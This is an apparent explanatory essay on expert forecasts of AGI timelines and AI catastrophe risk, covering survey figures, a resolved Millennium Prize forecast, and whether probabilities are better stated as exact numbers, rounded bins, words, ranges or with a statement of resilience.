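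The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that the panel will not agree on AGI this century. To include it, multiply each conditional probability by 0.8:

- by 2039: 0.8 × 25% = 20%
- by 2050: 0.8 × 50% = 40%
- by 2065: 0.8 × 75% = 60%

The overall chance reaches 50% in 2057 or 2058, about halfway between the last two dates. This is approximate, because the expert with the middle probability may not be the one with the middle date. But reporting the result as "experts expect AGI by 2050", without the condition, gives a date seven or eight years too early.

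Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, and their conditional median was 2047, which matches the HLMI date by coincidence. HLMI is the harder target because it covers physical work and requires machines to be cheaper than people. Its 2047 date also comes from averaged curves that include people who answered "never", which the researchers entered as a wait of 100 million years.

LEAP's risk figures are conditional on the speed of AI progress. In May and June 2026, it asked experts about an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's probability of such a catastrophe by 2100 as 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best people at both mental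 and physical work. Calculating an overall p(doom) from these figures also requires the probability of each scenario. LEAP has a moderate scenario too, but if slow and rapid progress were the only possibilities, the overall risk would be 2.8% if rapid progress had a 10% chance and 6% if it had a 50% chance.

Murphy and colleagues reported in 2025 that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030, but that figure should not be used as the missing number in the calculation above. The question was about how LEAP's own panelists would classify AI progress in 2030, so an answer may be a forecast of how the panel will split. Someone who expects 23% of panelists to choose "rapid" and the rest to choose something slower could be almost certain that progress will *not* be rapid. In a comment beneath the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, a reader credits titotal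 with a full analysis of the error and thanks the institute for revising both its report and the post. The 2026 AGI question also relies on the panel's opinion, but it avoids this confusion because it is about the probability that a majority will agree.

### Forecasts of a Millennium Prize solution

Most of these medians concern events decades away, but one forecast has already been tested. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven famous mathematics problems, each with a $1 million prize, and people had solved only one by 2025. That year, the median LEAP expert gave a 60% chance that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" one by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave less than 30%, and a quarter gave more than 81%. Bazir's *LEAP Experts Forecast 18% of Work Hours AI-Assisted by 2030* reports a figure of 20% for 2030.

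The event came in 2026. In September, an internal OpenAI model settled the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for moving fluids can break down. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had made with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets computers check each logical step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day, after several independent checking programs accepted it and two tools confirmed that it proved the right statement.

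The LEAP question is therefore answered, 14 years before its deadline. Under the Brier score, the median forecast of 60% scores 0.16, while an expert who said 81% scores 0.04 and one who said 30% scores 0.49. The outcome is some evidence in favour of the more confident expert, since it was 2.7 times as likely on the 81% forecast as on the 30% forecast. It provides almost no evidence for choosing between close forecasts, since it favours 61% over 60% by a ratio of only 1.02 to 1. It also doesn't refute the 20% forecast for 2030, because one in five events forecast at 20% should happen.

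The 2023 survey is harder to score. It asked when AI could solve one of a list of long-standing open problems, such as the Millennium Prize Problems, "without more input from humans". VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* reports that the 50% point was 27 years away, around 2050. The Riemann proof doesn't meet that condition. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites a description of months of repeated work with Claude under expert guidance. Navier–Stokes is a better candidate. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* credits the result to OpenAI's model, but also reports rumours about the proof's origins and OpenAI's denial of all allegations.

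Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) adds another condition, requiring both that the AI operate independently and that its solution be published in a peer-reviewed journal. The median among its 17 forecasters was December 2035. The Riemann proof has no human-readable paper, and Torres reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The same proof therefore settles LEAP's question, does not meet the 2023 survey's condition and leaves the Metaculus question open.

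If Navier–Stokes does count for the 2023 survey, how surprising it was depends on the early part of the averaged curve. An exponential curve (the simplest kind of gamma distribution) with a median of 27 years would give about a 7% chance of success within the first three years. That is a big miss, but the survey covered 39 tasks, and a few of them should produce surprises of this size, so it would be unfair to judge the whole survey by the most dramatic one. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares predictions from the 2016 survey with what had happened by the time of the article, and finds errors in both directions. AI matched humans at transcribing accented speech in 2022, four years before the 50% date for that task, but the 50% date for human-level phone banking, 2022, had passed without AI reaching that level.

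In more recent misses, AI has mostly advanced faster than forecast, as it did on the mathematics olympiad and AI benchmarks in the XPT. In LEAP's April–May 2026 survey, the median expert predicted that by the end of the year the best AI model would have an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours, up from a starting figure of 1.5 hours on 20 April. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, the evaluation group METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

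These results are a reason to shift timelines somewhat earlier, but they don't show by how many years. They are closely related, since the same advances could have produced most of them. They concern mathematics, software and academic tests, while HLMI also requires machines to do physical jobs such as wiring a house, which the 2023 respondents placed among the later of the 39 tasks.

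## Would rounding, ranges or words be better than exact numbers?

In 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance that a force of Cuban exiles could overthrow Fidel Castro at about 30%. Their written advice to President Kennedy said only that the plan had "a fair chance of success". Brigadier General David Gray, who wrote the advice, thought readers would take this to mean "not too good". Kennedy took it as encouraging and authorized the Bay of Pigs invasion, which failed. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) uses the story to show the harm vagueness can do.

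A forecaster who doubts the last digit of her p(doom) can round the figure, give a range or use words instead. Any of these would avoid false precision, but might also leave out something she knows.

### What rounding costs

Friedman and colleagues measured that loss using 888,328 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, which took part in forecasting tournaments sponsored by a US intelligence research agency from 2011 to 2015. The forecasts came from 1,832 people and covered 380 yes-or-no questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a given date. The researchers divided the 0–100% scale into equal bins, moved each forecast to the midpoint of its bin and recalculated the Brier scores. They tested different numbers of bins. Seven bins correspond to a list of verbal categories for US intelligence analysts, from "remote" to "almost certain". Three correspond to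 low, moderate and high confidence, and two to phrases such as "we judge", which imply only that something is probably true.

| Forecasts rounded to | All forecasters | Untrained people working alone | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven bins | 1.9% worse | 0.5% worse | 40% worse |
| Three bins | 11.8% worse | 5.9% worse | 236% worse |
| Two bins | 31.4% worse | 15.0% worse | 562% worse |

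These are averages across questions. The 1.9% loss could be due to chance, although the median loss of 1.2% was statistically significant.

The superforecasters' losses look enormous partly because their scores were so good before rounding. If a superforecaster gives an event a 2% chance and it doesn't happen, her Brier score is 0.0004. Rounding to two bins turns 2% into 25% and raises the score to 0.0625, which is 156 times as high but still fairly good. The researchers calculated the percentage loss for each question before averaging, so easy questions like this one have a large effect on the average. The superforecasters' median losses were 10%, 55% and 142%, still far larger than anyone else's.

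The study gives less support to using single percentage points. Friedman and colleagues also looked for the smallest number of bins into which a person's forecasts could be rounded without making their scores statistically detectably worse. For the average superforecaster, that number was 11.3, which makes each bin about nine percentage points wide. About three-quarters of all forecasts were multiples of 5%. An hour of probability training, given to a random subset of forecasters, increased the number of useful bins, while education and numeracy made no detectable difference.

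### From geopolitics to AI catastrophe

Forecasters in the project made their predictions an average of 76 days before the question closed. Precision helped with both the longer and shorter forecasts, but every question had to resolve during the project, so the results can't show whether people can make equally fine distinctions about the year 2100.

The results of rounding are also mixed for the low probabilities that many people give for AI catastrophe. When Friedman and colleagues rounded forecasts between 0 and 14% to the midpoint of that bin, the average Brier score for all forecasters got 3.4% worse, but the median improved by 0.5%. Under the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, rounding improved both the average and the median, probably because many people had been too confident and rounding moved their forecasts away from zero. Superforecasters' scores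 in this bin got much worse.

Seven bins would also be too coarse for the debate about AI. The XPT medians for extinction, 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts, both fall in the lowest bin, so rounding would change both to 7.1% and hide an eightfold disagreement.

The Brier score barely penalizes an error of this kind. If the true probability is 2%, a forecaster who reports 7% can expect her score to be worse by (0.07 − 0.02)², or 0.0025. The expected penalty is the same for reporting 55% when the true probability is 50%. But if a catastrophe would kill a billion people, going from 2% to 7% raises the expected number of deaths from 20 million to 70 million, a factor of 3.5, while going from 50% to 55% raises it by a tenth. The logarithmic score penalizes the first error about five times as heavily as the second.

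Decisions about catastrophes often depend on small probabilities. Suppose a precaution would remove the risk entirely and costs 5% of the damage that a catastrophe would do. It is worth paying for if the risk is 7%, but not if it is 2%. A small average loss on the Brier score is therefore weak evidence that rounding is harmless for p(doom).

### Do numbers create an illusion of rigor?

*Communicating Uncertainty* reports that some experts avoid numbers because they feel an explicit probability conveys more precision than they have. If they are right, people who hear "65%" should be too ready to act on it. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) tested this in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* on 407 national security officials, mostly US military officers, and 3,017 members of the public recruited online.

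In the first experiment, participants read about proposed operations, such as a raid to rescue hostages in Syria. Some read that the hostages were "likely" to be at the site, and others that there was a 65% chance. The numbers made people more cautious. Among 199 officials who read only the hostage story, average support for the raid was 5.33 out of 7 with words and 4.52 with numbers. Support for waiting for more information was 3.14 with words and 4.11 with numbers. The numbers also lowered support among the public, but support barely changed in the other group of officials (208 people).

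This counts against the idea that numbers make decision-makers bolder, but both versions of the story included a warning that the estimates were subjective and based on incomplete information. Headlines often quote a p(doom) without such a warning. The experiment also compared words with round percentages, so it can't show how people would react to 17.42% instead of 17%.

The second experiment tested how using numbers affects forecasters themselves. Participants judged the chances that 35 statements, mostly about current affairs, were true. They answered either in percentages or by choosing one of seven verbal categories. Officials who used percentages had Brier scores 14% worse than those who used words. Their answers averaged 26 percentage points from 50%, compared with 19 for officials who used words, and this extra confidence explained their worse scores.

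This is compatible with the Good Judgment results because the two studies tested different things. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser converted both words and percentages into the same seven categories before scoring them, so their comparison measured how the answer format affected people's judgment, not whether finer digits added value. Part of the gap may also come from how the researchers interpreted the words, since it fell to 6% when they used the meanings people usually give to such phrases.

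Using numbers lowered scores mainly among the weakest participants. Among officials who scored above the median, results with numbers and words did not differ significantly. Verbal categories may therefore help people with little practice at estimating probabilities, probably including many of those asked for a p(doom) in interviews. Someone who has already worked out a careful number would benefit less from putting it into words.

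### One estimate in several forms

Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 7%. She knows that the figure is shaky. If she studied the question for another month, she thinks there is an 80% chance that she would end up at 3% and a 20% chance that she would end up at 23%. She could report her view in any of these forms:

| Form | What she would report |
|---|---|
| Nearest 10% | 10% |
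| Nearest 5% | 5% |
| Midpoint of seven equal bins | 7.1%, the same as for any figure from 0 to 14% |
| Nearest whole doubling of the odds | 5.9%, or odds of 16 to 1 against |
| Words, with seven equal categories | "Remote" |
| Words, with the US Director of National Intelligence's categories | "Very unlikely" |
| Range | 3% to 23% |
| Exact figure with its resilience | 7%, probably falling to 3% after a month's study but possibly rising to 23% |

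Rounding is quick and familiar, but the result depends on the scale. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Confidence Confusion* points out that rounding a probability, its odds or the logarithm of its odds can give very different answers. Writing the probability as "1 in X" can also change the result. A 7% chance is about 1 in 14, which becomes 1 in 10, or 10%, if X is rounded to the nearest ten. Rounding the percentage to the nearest five gives 5%.

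Rounding too early causes further errors. If the 7% came from multiplying a 26% chance of one step by a 27% chance of the next, rounding both to 30% first would give 9%. A forecaster who wants a round answer should round only after finishing the calculation.

niplav (2023), in *Precision of Sets of Forecasts*, argues for measuring precision in log-odds, because equal steps in percentage points are not equally important everywhere on the scale. The odds for a probability p are p/(1 − p), and taking their logarithm in base 2 gives an answer in bits. Each bit doubles or halves the odds. Going from 50% to 55% is a change of 0.3 bits, while going from 2% to 7% is a change of 1.9 bits. One bit in either direction from 7% gives 3.6% or 13.1%. On this scale, rounding can no longer treat 0.38% and 7% as near neighbours.

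niplav suggests testing how many digits are useful by adding random noise to a forecaster's past predictions in log-odds and increasing it until the scores clearly get worse. If half a bit of noise doesn't worsen the scores, distinctions finer than that were probably worthless. This method avoids a weakness of rounding, which can improve a forecast by luck. In one of niplav's examples, rounding moves a forecast from 75% to 77% for an event that happened.

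The method still needs a large set of resolved forecasts, and someone has to decide how much worse counts as "clearly worse". It also can't show whether a single number is based on evidence. A reader of niplav's post imagines two people who both give a 32.69230769% chance of drawing a red marble from an urn. One has counted 17 red marbles among 52 and the other has made the number up, but both will get the same score on that draw. A p(doom) has the same problem, which is why Narayanan and Kapoor want to see a relevant track record.

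Words hide the exact number, but readers then have to supply their own. Under the scheme with seven equal categories, "remote" covers 0 to 14%, while the Director of National Intelligence defines it as 1 to 5%. The forecaster's 7% is therefore "remote" on one official list and "very unlikely" on the other. Readers without either list usually take "very unlikely" to mean about 8%, which is close to the forecaster's number. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser put the everyday meaning of "remote" at about 3%, a figure borrowed from studies of "almost never". A reader who took it that way would expect less than half the harm that the forecaster does.

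### Ranges, and what happens when someone must choose

A range of 3% to 23% seems more honest than 7% because it shows how unsure the forecaster is, but it doesn't show that she considers the low end much more probable. A reader who thinks every value in the range is equally likely will settle on the midpoint, 13%, nearly twice her actual estimate. Friedman and colleagues note that someone who thinks a probability is equally likely to lie anywhere within a range should expect the event as often as someone who states the midpoint.

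Many philosophers hold that when evidence is thin, a rational person's belief may itself be a range, with no exact probability behind it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares such a belief to a committee whose members each hold an exact probability. For the forecaster, one member might say 3%, another 7% and another 23%, with no rule for weighting them.

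*Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp* (Elga 2010) argues against imprecise probabilities, but first gives an example that shows their appeal. A stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste from a bag. Nothing in this evidence seems to justify a 54% chance, or any other exact chance, that the next object will be toothpaste. The philosopher James Joyce, whom Elga quotes, calls imprecise beliefs "the proper response to unspecific evidence". Mark Kaplan calls the demand for exact probabilities "the sin of false precision". On their view, even a perfect reasoner with the same evidence should decline to pick a number.

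Imprecise probabilities can also explain choices that no single probability can. In a problem devised by Daniel Ellsberg, an urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown mixture. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would also rather bet on "not red" than on "not blue". If they were using exact probabilities, the first preference would imply that they think red is more likely than blue, and the second that they think blue is more likely than red. Someone whose probability for blue ranges from zero to two-thirds can reasonably prefer the known odds both times.

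Elga's objection is that such a person can turn down free money. Suppose your probability of rain tomorrow is the whole range from 10% to 80%. You know that you will receive two offers in quick succession, and that your opinion about the rain won't change between them:

- Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't.
- Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't.

Taking both bets guarantees a $5 profit. Someone with an exact probability should want Bet A if that probability is below 60% and Bet B if it is above 40%, so they should accept at least one. For someone using the range, each bet looks good at one end and bad at the other, so turning down either one seems permissible. But turning down both means giving up a certain $5.

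One fix is to judge every bet by the midpoint of the range, here 45%. Elga replies that this makes the range pointless, because the person acts exactly like someone whose probability is 45%. Another fix is to let the first choice narrow the range, so that someone who refuses Bet A is committed to thinking that rain is fairly likely. But then choosing to wear a raincoat would also be a reason to expect rain, which is absurd.

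Isaac Levi, a leading defender of imprecise probabilities, accepts the result that Elga finds absurd. He thinks a rational person need not judge both bets by the same probability, and that requiring this would make people's judgments too rigid. Elga admits he has no further argument against someone who sees nothing wrong with refusing both bets.

Levi's position is coherent, but it gives little help to a government deciding whether to take the precaution that is worthwhile only if the probability is above 5%. The committee's 3% member would reject the precaution and the 23% member would approve it. The government still has to approve or reject it, and so has to act as if the probability were either above or below 5%. If it wants its decisions on many such measures to be consistent, it will need something close to a single number.

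Elga argues that a perfectly rational person has an exact probability, but he allows that the same evidence might permit several different ones. One forecaster could reasonably say 7% and another 9%. His argument for exactness rests on the need to choose consistently, so even if he is right, it provides no evidence that 7% is more accurate than 9%.

It is also harder to reward forecasters for reporting ranges honestly. The Brier score encourages honesty because a forecaster expects her best score only when she reports her real probability. Scoring rules with this property are called strictly proper. *Scoring Imprecise Credences* (Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, 2016) draws on a proof that no strictly proper rule exists for imprecise probabilities. A tournament could still collect ranges, but it couldn't give forecasters the same incentive to report them honestly.

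### Keeping the number and stating its resilience

Gregory Lewis's *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty* (2020) proposes keeping the exact figure and saying how much it might change. For example, a forecaster could say "0.37" and add that an hour's thought would probably change it by a factor of two. This solves the main problem with the range of 3% to 23%, since readers get both the 7% they need for a decision and a warning about how unstable it is.

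Lewis argues that even unreliable digits can be useful. A forecaster may be unable to show that her 42% events happen less often than her 43% events, but if her judgment is any good, they probably do. Rounding can therefore lose information even when the loss isn't statistically detectable. This is a good reason to keep the digits in a calculation, though the benefit can be too small to matter. Lewis accepts that someone going into town should say "back in a quarter of an hour" rather than give a central estimate of 13 minutes with error bars.

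A statement of resilience also has to be consistent with the estimate. The forecaster's two possible future estimates, weighted by their probabilities, average to her present one: 0.8 × 3% + 0.2 × 23% = 7%. If they averaged 5%, she would expect further study to lower her estimate, so she should lower it now. Readers can check this arithmetic, and after a month they can compare her new estimate with her prediction. If she makes similar predictions about many of her estimates, readers can judge from her record whether she understands how unstable they are, long before anyone knows whether AI causes a catastrophe.

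However, an estimate may be stable because the person who made it is stubborn. The worried and sceptical groups in the XPT's follow-up project barely changed their minds, so each could truthfully have called its figure resilient, although the two figures differed by a factor of 250. Lewis suggests another version that handles this better, in which forecasters say how far they expect their estimate to be from another good judge's. The forecaster could report 7% and add that she expects a group of superforecasters to give a median between 0.2% and 5%. This would warn readers that her figure is unusually high, and they could compare the median she predicted with that of the XPT superforecasters.
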